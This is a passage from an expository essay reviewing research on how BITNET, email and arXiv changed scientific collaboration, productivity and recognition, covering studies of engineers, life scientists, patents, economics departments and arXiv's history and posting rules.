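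The choice of journals also limits what the study can show. The seven journals published 1,989 papers in 1981 but only 1,401 in 1991, so more joint papers meant a larger share of joint papers, not necessarily more research. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether BITNET made engineers more productive. They think the pattern extends beyond engineering, and point to the fading advantage of elite economics departments over the same decades.

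### Life scientists

A study of individual scientists could show whether the gains went to people at the periphery as well as to their institutions. In the working paper *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions between 1969 and 1993. They knew when each scientist's institution had joined BITNET, so they did not have to rely on scientists' memories of their email use. They measured how many papers each scientist published per year, how many new co-authors they gained, and the average impact factor (a score based on how often other papers cite a journal's articles) of the journals they published in.

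In the working paper BITNET made no significant difference to the average scientist. The averages concealed differences between groups:

| Group | Papers per year | New co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Universities ranked 1–25 | no gain | no significant gain |
| Universities ranked 26–50 | +17% | +13% |
| Universities ranked below 50 | +6% | about +7%, just short of significance |

Women's output rose by about 13 percent, significantly more than men's, and their gain in new co-authors was 14 percent greater than men's. Ding and colleagues had expected this because women often have less freedom to move for a job, which makes distant colleagues more valuable to them. Mid-career scientists, 9 to 14 years after the doctorate, increased their output by about 16 percent, while those with more than 20 years' experience did not benefit.

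The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), covers a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and reports that BITNET had a positive effect on scientists overall. The earlier version found no overall effect, so the average seems sensitive to the choice of sample or method. The finding about groups is sturdier, because in both versions women and scientists outside the elite universities gained more papers and new co-authors. The published abstract calls information technology "an equalizing force".

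In the working paper, however, only scientists at the top 25 universities moved into higher-ranking journals after BITNET arrived, with the average impact factor rising 11 percent. If this is right, BITNET narrowed the gap in the number of papers but widened the gap in journal quality, which may matter more for recognition. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on papers and co-authors, because an impact factor describes a journal rather than an individual paper, and the title and abstract of the published version no longer mention quality.

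Two other features of the study limit how much equality it shows. Universities ranked between 26 and 50 are outside the elite but still among the best in a sample of 430. The gains were smaller further down the ranking, as in electrical engineering. Access was also unequal. Nearly all of the top 25 had joined BITNET within five years, but only about half of the institutions outside the top 50 had joined by 1990, and scientists at the rest could not benefit from it.

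The comparison is also less strict than the one for engineering, because the main models did not include a separate constant for each scientist. They therefore partly compare different people at different universities, and better-managed universities may have joined BITNET earlier. Ding and colleagues chose this approach to estimate the effects of gender and rank, and report that models with individual constants gave largely consistent results.

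### Patents and new teams

Wernsdorf and colleagues studied a different kind of output, patents. They counted the patents that inventors within 15 miles of a university filed on a university's behalf, and compared each university that joined BITNET with universities that had not yet joined but later did. This avoids a weakness in the equation for engineering, which also compares pairs that join later with pairs already on BITNET. If the benefits build up over several years, the earlier pairs are still improving, and that comparison can understate the effect. Wernsdorf and colleagues got similar results when they used stricter comparison groups and newer versions of difference-in-differences.

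Before universities joined, patenting in the two groups followed the same trend. Afterwards, patenting near connected universities rose by 0.3 patents a year per 100,000 local people, about a third of the average there. A model of proportional changes gives a smaller increase of 11 percent. The average patent received about 13 percent fewer citations, so the additional patents were probably somewhat less important than the rest.

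Nearly all of the increase was in patents that cited scientific articles or built on other patents that did. About three-quarters of it came from patents with more than one inventor, and most of these were by teams that had never patented together before. This is the best evidence from BITNET that a network created new working relationships as well as maintaining old ones. But a team counted as new if it had a single new member, who could have been a student in the same laboratory. Patents with inventors near two different BITNET universities grew about sevenfold, but from a very small base, and they made up less than half of the increase in team patents.

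Universities in less densely populated areas gained more, the opposite of what the engineering study might suggest. Wernsdorf and colleagues divided the universities by local population density and found a gain of 0.58 patents per 100,000 people in the less dense half and 0.05 in the denser half. Part of this difference comes from measuring patents relative to population. One more patent a year is 1 per 100,000 people in a district of 100,000, but only 0.05 per 100,000 in a city of two million. The increase came mainly from universities that already held more patents than the median, although the difference between them and the others was not statistically significant. The remote universities that gained were therefore not necessarily weak ones.

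Wernsdorf and colleagues also examined patents by company inventors who had no link to a university and no access to BITNET. They found no significant change, which counts against the idea that the regions around connected universities were simply booming. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on university patents.

The two results on distance can both be right. BITNET was more valuable to an engineering department with a leading university across town, because the department's members could meet their partners as well as write to them. A university in a small town had fewer such neighbours, so it had more to gain from reaching people elsewhere, if it had inventors who could use what they learned.

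## Economics departments before and after the Internet

BITNET changed which universities' researchers wrote papers together, but studies of it do not show whether a researcher still needed to work at a leading university. Professors at leading universities publish more than professors elsewhere, possibly because productive colleagues help them, for example by commenting on drafts. Economists call the gain in output from having productive colleagues nearby a spillover. Leading universities may also hire people who would publish a lot anywhere, which is agglomeration without any spillover. Email could make spillovers less local, since a colleague can comment on a draft from another city, but it would do less to disperse people who had gathered at a university for its prestige.

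### Following people who moved

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, tried to separate the two in economics and finance. They traced the careers of 3,262 people who had held a post at one of the top 25 North American universities between 1970 and 2001, and matched them to articles in 41 journals. They measured output in quality-adjusted pages, dividing each article's pages equally among its authors and weighting them by how often other articles cited the journal, with the *American Economic Review* set at 1. Two authors who shared a 20-page article in a journal with half that weight would get 5 pages each. They also estimated when the research for each article was done, because an economist may have changed jobs by the time it appeared.

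They treated each person's yearly output as a sum:

output = person + place + career stage + chance

"Person" is a constant for each individual. "Place" is what a university adds in a given decade, compared with working outside the top 25. "Career stage" covers rank and years since the doctorate. If an economist writes 3 pages a year at a lower-ranked university and 4.5 after moving to Chicago, the extra 1.5 pages, adjusted for career stage, count as evidence of what Chicago adds.

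In the 1970s, an economist who moved into a top-five department could expect to produce 1.68 more pages a year, a 60 percent increase over the average of 2.79. By the 1990s this gain had almost disappeared. Of 25 economics departments, 17 significantly raised their members' output in the 1970s and five lowered it. In the 1990s, two raised it and nine lowered it. In finance, the number of departments that raised output fell from 16 to four.

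### A smaller place effect and a larger gap

The leading universities nevertheless pulled further ahead in average output.

| Pages per person per year | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at the top 25 | 3.37 | 3.86 | 3.55 |
| Average elsewhere | 2.82 | 2.48 | 2.11 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Place effect of the top 25, economics | 0.84 | 0.49 | −0.48 |
| Place effect of the top 25, finance | 1.03 | 0.44 | −0.28 |

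The averages in the second row cover only people who worked at a top-25 university at some other point in their careers, so they don't describe the whole profession. Among them, the advantage of those currently at a top-25 university grew from 20 percent to 68 percent.

The gap combines the effect of the place and differences between the people. In the 1970s the place effect was larger than the whole gap, which implies that people at the top 25 would have produced slightly less than the others if everyone had worked at the same university. In the 1990s the place effect was slightly negative, so differences between people, including their career stages, must account for 1.7 to 1.9 pages a year. This calculation is rough because the averages combine economics and finance, but it suggests that leading departments once made their members more productive and later mainly gathered people who were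 already productive. The gap in citations widened less, from 4.1 per person per year in the 1970s to 4.5 in the 1990s.

Prestige may explain why productive people kept gathering in the same departments. Kim and colleagues found higher average output at universities with highly ranked undergraduate programmes and at those whose departments had published more ten years earlier. Professors may accept a lower salary at a university that makes them more productive, and the university would have to pay more once that benefit shrinks. Kim and colleagues found that full professors' average salary rose by about $2,900 more for each page by which their university's place effect fell. However, the salaries were averages across all subjects, and the equation explained less than a tenth of the variation in pay rises.

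Kim and colleagues also cite Oyer (2006), who found that new economists placed in top departments went on to better careers in the 1990s but did not become more productive. An economist elsewhere might therefore have written as much as one at Harvard and still received less recognition.

### How secure is the effect in the 1970s?

The estimates for the 1970s depend on fairly few moves. Kim and colleagues compared output in the two years before and after each move, leaving out the year of the move. Assistant and associate professors who moved up in the 1970s gained 2.0 pages a year, but there were only 31 such moves. For the 28 upward moves by full professors, the change was close to zero. If place mattered a great deal, people who moved down should have lost output. Full professors who moved down lost about one page a year and junior ones gained half a page, but neither change was statistically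 significant. The main estimates use more information because they cover whole careers, but the benefit may have gone mostly to young academics who were moving up.

A young academic's output might also have risen after a move because the university had picked someone about to do their best work. Kim and colleagues concede that the pattern for junior professors gives this explanation some support. But they argue that it could explain the later decline only if top universities had become worse at choosing people, whereas new recruits' lead over existing staff grew from 0.67 pages a year in the 1970s to 1.00 in the 1990s.

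They also predicted where each person would work, using factors such as age, previous location and flight time to the city where the person had been an undergraduate. The decline remained when they used these predicted locations instead of the actual ones. But the estimates were much less precise, and only six economics departments had a significantly positive effect in the 1970s, compared with 17 in the main analysis.

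### Colleagues, technology and other explanations

To test for spillovers more directly, Kim and coauthors averaged the recent output of each person's productive colleagues. When this average was one page higher, the person produced 0.16 more pages a year in the 1970s, 0.12 more in the 1980s and 0.13 fewer in the 1990s. The results were much the same among people who had always worked at top-25 universities.

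Kim and colleagues conclude that the advantage of elite universities declined because physical access to productive colleagues mattered less. Their figures only partly support this. When they added colleagues' output to the main equation, the number of economics departments with a positive place effect stayed at 17 for the 1970s and two for the 1990s. Either this measure misses much of how colleagues help each other, or something else about elite departments lost its value. One possibility is the presence of a journal editor in the department, which was associated with a larger place effect in economics in the 1970s but not in the 1990s.

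The link to communication technology is a conjecture, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They did not measure when each department got email or how much its members used it. The timing also fits the web poorly, because the place effect had already fallen by about 40 percent in economics and by more than half in finance between the 1970s and the 1980s, before the web existed. Kim and colleagues point out that long-distance calls and flights were getting cheaper throughout the period and that fax machines and overnight mail came before the web. These could explain a gradual decline, but so could many other changes over the same thirty years.

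Kim and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- **Other universities caught up.** They reject this because the gap in average output grew. However, their data leave out everyone who never worked at a top-25 university, so they cannot show how good other departments became. Their better evidence is that colleagues' output also stopped helping people within the top 25.
- **The leaders had a head start that wore off.** This is plausible for finance, which became a separate field only in the 1960s, but economics was long established by then.
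- **Famous economists stopped bothering with journals.** Glenn Ellison had found a trend of this kind at Harvard, where well-known professors could reach readers by posting papers online. It should have affected mainly full professors, since junior ones need journal articles to get tenure, but the place effect seemed to fall more sharply for junior professors.
- **Leading business schools put more effort into teaching.** *Business Week* began to rank their programmes around 1990. Economics departments were not under the same pressure, and the effect disappeared there too.

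They also cite co-authorship as evidence that the benefits of good colleagues had spread beyond the leading universities. Among articles with an author at a top-25 university, the share with a co-author outside the top 25 rose from about 32 percent in the early 1970s to 61 percent in 2004. But the share whose authors came from two or more top-25 universities and nowhere else also rose, from 3 to 9 percent. The share of all cross-university articles that included an outsider therefore fell from about 91 percent to 87 percent. Elite economists wrote many more articles with outsiders because economists wrote fewer articles alone, and there is no sign here that they came to prefer outsiders as partners.

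### Nearer in distance, further apart in subject

*Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?* (Rosenblat and Mobius, 2004) formalizes Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's argument about selective senders. In its model, people prefer partners who do similar work but find it harder to work with anyone far away.

In a small example, four economists each have time for one co-author. Ana and Ben work in Boston, and Carla and David work in Chicago. Ana and Carla study labour markets, while Ben and David study banking. A joint paper is worth 3 to each author if their subjects differ and 5 if they match. Working with someone in the other city reduces that value by 4 at first, and later by only 1.

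| Cost of distance | Local partner, different subject | Distant partner, same subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

At the higher cost, Ana works with Ben and Carla with David. When the cost falls, Ana switches to Carla and Ben to David. All four are better off by 1, and the two cities are now linked, but the researchers who study labour markets no longer work with those who study banking.

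With one partner each, news from Ana reaches just one other person in either case. To study how news spreads, Rosenblat and Mobius placed a large number of people around a circle, with two types alternating, and let each start four projects at a time. Everyone works with the two nearest people of their own type. For each of the other two projects, they choose between a next-door neighbour of the other type, at no cost, and someone of their own type four places away. They choose the distant partner if

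value of the distant project − cost of distance > value of the local project

Let p be the probability that someone chooses a distant partner of their own type. It rises as long-distance communication becomes easier. The share of messages that stay within a type, which Rosenblat and Mobius call group separation, is (1 + p)/2. This share is one-half when p is 0 and three-quarters when p is 0.5.

Individual separation is the average time that news takes to travel from one person to another. On a large circle, news moves outward in each direction at an average speed of

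(2 + 5p + p²)/(1 + p) places per period

This is 2 places when p is 0 and about 3.2 when p is 0.5, so news reaches most people sooner even though the two types talk to each other less. The delay in crossing between the types does not depend on the size of the circle, but the time needed to travel round it does, so in a large network the gain in speed outweighs the delay. If p reached 1, however, the two types would stop talking to each other and news would never cross between them.

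Everyone in the model has the same standing, so it contains no core or periphery. Still, it suggests that if there were a core, an economist at a remote college who works on the same subject as a leading figure elsewhere would become a more attractive partner. An economist whose main link to the core is a leading colleague in the same department, but in a different subject, may lose that link.

### Economists' co-authors

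Rosenblat and Mobius tested the model on 1,772 joint papers from eight leading economics journals, each with at least one author in the United States, and compared 1980–1989 with 1990–1998. They counted two authors as distant if they worked more than 200 kilometres apart, and as similar if the overlap between their earlier publications across 17 fields was above the median. For example, an author whose papers were split equally between labour and trade would have an overlap of 0.5 with one who had written only on labour.

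Among pairs within the United States, the share who worked more than 200 kilometres apart rose from 43 percent before 1980 to 50 percent in the 1980s and 55 percent in the 1990s. Rosenblat and Mobius estimate that the likelihood of a possible project with a distant partner going ahead, relative to one with a nearby partner, was about 30 percent higher in the 1990s than in the 1980s. They also estimate that economists had become about 20 percent less likely to carry out a project with a dissimilar partner.

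For pairs within the United States, the evidence on distance is stronger than the evidence on similarity. The similarity estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level in three versions of the analysis and not at all in the fourth. For pairs with one author abroad, the similarity estimate is significant at the 5 percent level but the distance estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Neither set of papers therefore supports both predictions at the 5 percent level. Rosenblat and Mobius also observed only the papers that economists published, not the projects they turned down, so they had to assume that the mix of potential partners was the same in both decades.

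To measure individual separation, they counted the steps between economists through chains of co-authors. They randomly deleted some links from the later network so that its authors had about as many co-authors as those in the earlier one. The average distance then fell by 7 percent, from 8.57 steps in 1969–1988 to 7.98 in 1979–1998. In networks that covered fifteen years instead of twenty, it fell by 16 percent. Without the deletions, the falls were 2 percent and 14 percent. Removing links shortened the average path because it also cut off some authors at the edge of the network, who were then left out of the average.

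The average individual separation covers only the largest connected cluster of co-authors, which had 3,443 members over the whole period, out of 8,838 authors in the data. More than half of the economists who published in these journals were therefore outside the cluster, many because they had never written a joint paper, although Rosenblat and Mobius describe the number outside it as small. The fall in individual separation shows that already connected economists moved closer together, not that outsiders joined them.

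### Which universities work together?

Similarity of rank may matter as much as similarity of subject. *Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones et al., 2008) examined 4.2 million papers from 662 US universities between 1975 and 2005. The share of papers by authors at two or more of these universities quadrupled to 32.8 percent in science and engineering and reached 34.4 percent in the social sciences.

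Jones et al. ranked universities by citations to papers that their researchers had written without outside partners, calling the top 5 percent tier I and the bottom 80 percent tier IV. They compared the actual pairings in 2001–2005 with those that random matching would produce. In science and engineering, tier I universities filled about 38 percent of the places on two-university papers. Random matching would therefore pair two tier I universities on about 14.6 percent of these papers (the square of the unrounded share). The actual figure was 16.6 percent, which is 14 percent higher.

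| Pairing, compared with random matching | Science and engineering | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I with tier I | 14% more common | 27% more common |
| Tier I with tier IV | 19% less common | 32% less common |

Pairings between top universities also became more common relative to random matching, while pairings between the top and bottom tiers became less common. Jones et al. conclude that social distance was becoming more important as geographical distance became less important.

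This preference for equals was modest. In science and engineering, 43 percent of two-university papers joined a tier I university with one from a lower tier, far more than the 16.6 percent that joined two from tier I. Because collaboration of every kind was growing, researchers at a lower-ranked university could write more papers with colleagues at top universities even as their university's share of the top universities' partnerships shrank. The BITNET result for middle-tier engineering departments is therefore compatible with growing stratification in science as a whole.

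Unequal partnerships also seem to have brought recognition to the lower-ranked partner. Papers that joined two tiers were usually cited more than the lower-ranked university's own papers and less than the higher-ranked one's, but their citation rates tended to be closer to those of the higher-ranked university. Partnerships between two tier I universities did best. In science and engineering, their papers were 6.2 percentage points more likely to receive above-average citations than papers coauthored within a single tier I university. Partnerships between two tier IV universities had no such advantage. Jones et al. controlled for subfield, team size and year, but not for individual authors' ability, and the best researchers at any university may find it easiest to attract outside partners.

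Their figures also weaken the case that the Internet caused the growth in collaboration. In science and engineering, the share of cross-university papers rose by about 0.8 percentage points a year throughout the period, apart from a 3.4-point jump in 1998. The social sciences showed little unusual acceleration in the 1990s. The average distance between collaborators in science and engineering rose only from 750 to 800 miles.

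Later work suggests that collaboration opened up more among countries than Jones et al. found among universities. Wagner, Whetsell and Leydesdorff (2016), in *Growth of International Collaboration in Science*, mapped which countries' researchers wrote papers together. The share of country pairs with joint papers rose from 13 percent in 1990 to 30 percent in 2013, while a measure of the network's dependence on a few hub countries fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Wagner and colleagues changed databases after 2000, which could account for some of this, but both trends continued between 2008 and 2013 within the same database. Their map does not distinguish between institutions, though, so two countries count as linked even if all their joint papers come from the leading university in each.

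## arXiv and physics

High-energy physics, the study of the smallest particles and the forces between them, is a better field for studying who could read new results and how soon, which co-authorship records do not show. Its researchers had exchanged preprints by post for decades before 1991, when some of them began to use the online archive now called arXiv. It soon held almost every paper in the field.

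### Preprints on paper

In 1965, while the NIH was still mailing papers to biologists, Michael Moravcsik proposed a central registry of preprints in particle physics. The US Atomic Energy Commission took an interest in a larger plan to distribute the preprints themselves, but the plan did not go ahead in the 1960s, and physicists continued to mail papers to each other.

Paul Ginsparg, the theoretical physicist who founded arXiv, describes in *First Steps Toward Electronic Research Communication* (1994) how printed preprints circulated from the mid-1970s. When a group finished a paper, it submitted it to a journal and mailed copies to a distribution list at the same time. A large group spent $15,000 to $20,000 a year on copying, postage and labour. Journals usually took six months to a year to publish, and people on the list did not wait. They decided from the title and abstract whether to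 read a preprint, and they checked the results for themselves.

Everyone else had to wait for the journal or rely on a colleague. In *It was twenty years ago today*, Ginsparg (2011) recalls that junior physicists depended on the generosity of those on the "A-list", and that researchers at less prestigious institutions often received nothing. Preprints sent overseas by ship arrived late, and some large institutions had copies lost or stolen.

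It is unclear how many physicists had to wait. In 1994 Ginsparg wrote that preprints went to "large distribution lists", but in 2011 he wrote that authors mailed them to "only a small number of people". Both may be true, since a rich laboratory could afford a longer list than a single author, but he gives no figures for either. He is also describing the system his invention replaced.

Physicists outside the lists could at least find out which preprints existed through SPIRES, a database at the SLAC laboratory in California that had listed both preprints and published papers since 1974. In the late 1980s its librarians told Ginsparg that they would have loved to store the full texts as well but lacked the staff.

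By then most physicists in the field wrote their papers in TeX, whose plain-text files were easy to email. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, collected preprints in one small area of theory and forwarded them by hand to over a hundred people, mostly graduate students and young postdocs. Her list helped junior physicists, but only those who knew about it.

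### Ginsparg's server

In June 1991, at the Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado, a physicist remarked that emailed papers might fill his disk quota while he was travelling. The remark gave Ginsparg the idea of a central archive that would announce new papers to everyone but send the full text only on request. He wrote the software in a few afternoons at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the first paper arrived on 14 August.

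The archive worked in three steps:

1. **Submission.** An author emailed a paper to the archive. The software stored it, numbered it and recorded the date. The author could replace it with a revised version later, but nobody else could.
2. **Listing.** Every subscriber received a daily email with the titles and abstracts of the new papers.
3. **Retrieval.** Readers who wanted a paper emailed a request, and the software sent it to them. Within a few years they could also download it from the web.

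Authors no longer chose who would receive a paper. A student in India and a professor at Princeton got the same listing at the same time if both had a network connection.

The archive started within existing circles, because its first 160 addresses came from email lists such as Cohn's, but within six months it reached most researchers in string theory and the more formal parts of quantum field theory. Ginsparg had expected about 100 papers a year and received 400 in the first half-year. He had planned to delete each paper after three months, when the printed copies would have caught up, but users wanted to keep them. By 1994 the original archive had 3,600 users, and the software served over 20,000 people in more than 60 countries, including mathematicians and astronomers.

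### How far it levelled access

In 1994 Ginsparg called the result "a form of democracy in research". He wrote that beginning graduate students now had the same access to new results as senior physicists, and that nobody needed the right connections to keep up. The claim about equal access follows from the way the system worked. His evidence for its effect on people at the periphery was messages from physicists in developing countries, who told him that they were no longer "out of the loop". Some felt that their papers got a fairer reading, because nobody could dismiss them for poor printing or cheap paper.

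These messages are believable, but they come from people who had a connection and were pleased enough to write. Physicists without a connection were still cut off. Even among users, web requests fell at weekends in 1994, and Ginsparg took this as a sign that many physicists could not easily get online on those days.

Better evidence came later from records of what physicists read. Gentil-Beccot, Mele and Brooks (2009), in *Citing and Reading Behaviours in High-Energy Physics*, found that for over a decade arXiv had held versions of 90 to 100 percent of the articles in the field's main journals. In October 2008 they also recorded which link SPIRES users clicked when offered both arXiv and the publisher's website. Users chose arXiv more than four times as often.

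Convenience explains part of this preference. The arXiv link led straight to the full text, while the publisher's link usually led only to the abstract. Authors often updated the arXiv version to match the published one, so readers lost little by skipping the journal. Gentil-Beccot and colleagues did not compare readers at leading laboratories with readers elsewhere. But if physicists in general read the free copy, there was little advantage in getting a private one. This is good evidence that arXiv equalised access to finished papers among physicists who were online.

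Not every field followed physics. Kling and McKim (2000) argue in *Not Just a Matter of Time* that electronic media spread unevenly because scientific fields communicate differently, on paper as well as online. Physicists already relied on preprints, so Ginsparg only had to make this practice faster and open to more people. In 2011, he suggested that biomedical researchers tended to recognise only a refereed article as a claim to a discovery, and that they worried unrefereed results could mislead the public about health.

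### More citations for papers on arXiv

Gentil-Beccot and colleagues also report an "immense citation advantage" for papers on arXiv. They divided 286,180 papers from 1991 to 2007 into those that appeared only on arXiv, only in a journal, or in both. They calculated how often physicists cited each group's papers from the previous two years. In 2008, papers that had appeared in both received, on average, five times as many citations as papers in either other group.

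This does not prove that posting a paper on arXiv attracts citations. By 2000 nearly everyone in the field posted, and the few who did not may have done work that attracted little interest anyway. Papers both on arXiv and in journals already had a twofold citation advantage in 1993, when posting was still unusual, but influential physicists may have been the first to post, or authors may have posted only their best work. Gentil-Beccot and colleagues raise these possibilities themselves. Papers only on arXiv did no better than papers only in journals, so posting alone was not enough to bring recognition.

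Their evidence that arXiv sped up research is stronger. Among 4,839 articles published in 2005, counting citations through the end of the following two years, those on arXiv received 20 percent of their citations before journal publication, so other physicists were using the results while the journals were still processing the papers.

Even if posting a paper on arXiv attracts citations, it can't give one physicist an advantage over another when both do it. In two leading journals, 96.4 percent of the articles from 1998 to 2007 were on arXiv. Readers who could get every paper still had to choose which ones to read and cite.

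Physicists at large laboratories kept an advantage in that choice. In 2007 the *Journal of High Energy Physics* began making articles free on its website if they had an author from certain institutions, including SLAC and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. These articles were cited more than others in the journal, but so were articles from the same institutions between 2002 and 2006. Free access to the journal version therefore seems to have made little difference. The large laboratories were ahead even though nearly all papers, from every kind of institution, were already free on arXiv. Gentil-Beccot and colleagues did not investigate whether this was because the laboratories produced better papers or because they were better known.

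### First in the daily list

Every subscriber received the list at the same time, but a paper's place on it depended on when it was submitted. From late 2001, arXiv sent out a list at 20:00 US Eastern time of the papers it had received by 16:00 that day. Later papers went into the next day's list, roughly in order of arrival, so a paper submitted just after 16:00 would appear near the top.

Haque and Ginsparg (2009) examined whether this mattered. They used lists from 2002 to 2004 in astrophysics and in two branches of high-energy physics, theory and phenomenology, which is closer to experiment. The lists averaged 30 papers a day in astrophysics, 13 in theory and 16 in phenomenology. Each entry included the whole abstract, so only the first two papers fitted on a normal screen.

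Many astrophysicists competed for the top places. arXiv received five times as many papers in the ten minutes after the deadline as in any ten-minute period outside the first half-hour. The median paper from those ten minutes later received 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted after the first half-hour. These authors may have hurried to submit the papers they knew were good. To separate the effect of position from this self-promotion, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that were listed first although their authors had not submitted early. This could happen if nobody had submitted just after the deadline, or if arXiv's staff had removed an earlier paper from the list.

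The table shows how much higher the medians were for papers in first place than for papers further down.

| Section | Citations, all first papers | Citations, first by accident | Early downloads, all first papers | Early downloads, first by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| High-energy theory | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
| High-energy phenomenology | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

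In phenomenology, for example, papers listed first by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 7 for those in fifth to tenth place. The order of the list was visible for only one day, but the difference remained several years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that extra readers on the first day may lead to a few early citations, which then draw more.

The papers that came first by accident were not a random sample, however. *Last but not Least* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2010) later broke the figures down by continent. Among theory papers from Europe, those that came first by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 8 for those in the middle of the list. The medians were 12 and 11 for North America, and both were 8 for Asia. The effect in theory therefore came mostly from Europeans, who had usually submitted these papers long after normal working hours. If physicists who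 work late also tend to write papers that are cited more, part of the apparent effect of position is a difference between authors. The evidence from phenomenology is more convincing, because both Europeans and North Americans had much higher medians in first place than in the middle.

Haque and Ginsparg also found an advantage at the end of the list. Among theory papers, those that arrived in the 20 minutes before the deadline and were listed last had a median of 19.5 citations. Some readers looked at the list in reverse order, and others may have paid more attention again near the end.

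The 16:00 New York deadline fell in the late evening in western Europe and between one and five in the morning in India, China, Korea and Japan. Asian physicists who submitted during their working day usually landed in the middle of the list. But few people anywhere exploited the deadline. Only about 3 percent of papers in the two branches of high-energy physics arrived in the 20 minutes after it, so competition for first place cannot explain large differences between continents.

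### Citations by continent

There were large differences. Haque and Ginsparg sorted the same papers by the submitting author's email address and compared median citations:

| Section | North America | Europe | Asia | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 12 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| High-energy theory | 13 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| High-energy phenomenology | 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

More than ten years after arXiv began, the typical North American paper received about twice as many citations as the typical Asian one in both branches of high-energy physics, although readers could get both just as easily. In the middle of the list, the differences between continents were smaller, and most were too small to distinguish from chance.

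These figures show unequal recognition but not its cause. Haque and Ginsparg did not compare papers of equal quality, and they note that the Asian countries differed widely in economic and academic development. The figures also cover only three years, so they do not show whether the gap was wider before 1991. The physicists who told Ginsparg that their work was getting a fairer reading may therefore have been right.

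### Who can post

Ginsparg recalls explaining email to the Harvard physicist Sidney Coleman in the early 1980s. Coleman replied, "The problem with the global village is all the global-village idiots." In arXiv's first years, few people outside universities were online, and the archive needed almost no editorial control. But by 1994 Ginsparg was worried about "crackpots" with perpetual-motion machines. He suggested starting with a set of trusted users, who could admit others and would be responsible for them.

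arXiv now has a similar system, called endorsement. Before submitting a first paper in a subject, an author may need an established arXiv author in that subject to vouch for them. The endorser checks that the paper belongs in the subject but does not review it in detail. arXiv advises newcomers to ask someone they know personally, such as a thesis adviser. Those who don't know anyone suitable can look up the authors of papers they have cited and write to them, though not to many at once.

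Until 21 January 2026, authors with an email address from a recognised university or research institution usually did not need a personal endorsement to submit to arXiv. Since then, first-time authors with such an address have needed one unless they qualify in another way. According to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, mathematics authors may qualify automatically if they both have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author has already submitted.

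The old rule favoured people at recognised institutions over independent researchers. The new one also makes posting harder for students at small universities where nobody posts on arXiv. A student whose adviser is an established author can get an endorsement from the adviser, while others may have to persuade a stranger. Ginsparg's claim that physicists no longer need the right connections still holds for reading papers, but less so for posting them.

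An endorsed author's paper must still get past arXiv's moderators, volunteers who can reject it or move it to another subject. In *Automating the Horae*, Reyes-Galindo (2016) examines how the moderators and their software filter submissions. One moderator told him that arXiv "is not a regular publication path". Rejected authors can post their papers on their own websites or send them to a journal, but the papers won't appear in the list that physicists read every day.

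### Tighter rules since 2025

In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section, which AI alignment researchers also use, began requiring review articles and position papers to be accepted by a journal or conference before they are posted, according to its announcement, *Attention Authors* (2025). Researchers can still post new results without peer review. But review articles and position papers are the kinds of paper that an outsider can write without a laboratory or much computing power, and they now have to wait for referees.

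Since February 2026 arXiv has also required an English version of every paper, so authors who write in another language must provide a translation before posting. Physics Today reports that only about 1 percent of submissions are in other languages. One of them, a French paper on algebraic geometry from 2005, has over 1,200 citations.

arXiv tightened its rules further as AI tools made papers quicker to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months also produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a limit on submissions in every subject, which Boboris calls a stopgap. According to The Insider (2026), each person may submit two papers a month, and rejected papers count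 towards the limit.

Few researchers write more than two papers a month, so most will not notice the limit. It is stricter for people who work alone, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Five collaborators who take turns uploading could post ten papers a month with all their names on them.

Authors can also lose the right to post for a year if they submit AI-generated text they have plainly not checked, such as references to papers that don't exist. CERN Courier (2026) reports that some of them will then have to pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv accepts their work again. Rejections have become more common, and the number of papers arXiv holds for closer inspection has risen even faster. These delays affect honest authors too, but the limits may still help unknown authors overall if they keep the daily lists short enough to read.

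### Before and beyond the paper

arXiv opened up finished papers, but some physicists still learn of results earlier. Large experiments have thousands of members, and a collaboration reviews a paper internally before anyone may post it. Members can therefore know about a result while outsiders are still waiting. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that in several cases a member had posted a paper without this clearance. If a paper from such a collaboration broke the rule on AI-generated text, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish the person responsible.

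There is much less evidence about contact between physicists than about access to papers. The studies of arXiv counted clicks, downloads and citations, not messages. A reader can use the archive to find a stranger working on the same problem and write to them, but may not get a reply. Ginsparg designed the archive for papers and deliberately left out ordinary conversation. In 1994 he suggested adding online discussions for approved users, which he thought would make a researcher's location matter less and less.

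Papers also leave out much of what researchers tell each other in person, such as which methods failed or, in Nirenberg's case, what would dissolve a protein. Ginsparg got the idea for the archive from a chance remark in Aspen. A physicist at a remote university could read the same papers as everyone in Aspen that summer but would not hear the conversations.

Early posting can also conflict with attempts to make recognition fairer. Many machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that a famous name doesn't help a weak paper. But a reviewer may have already seen the paper on arXiv with the names attached, which could help well-known authors but not unknown ones. How much this matters depends on how many reviewers see the preprint and how much a name influences them. A conference could ban posting until the reviews are finished, but outsiders would then wait months for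 results that the authors' friends could read immediately.

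## Online journals and who gets cited

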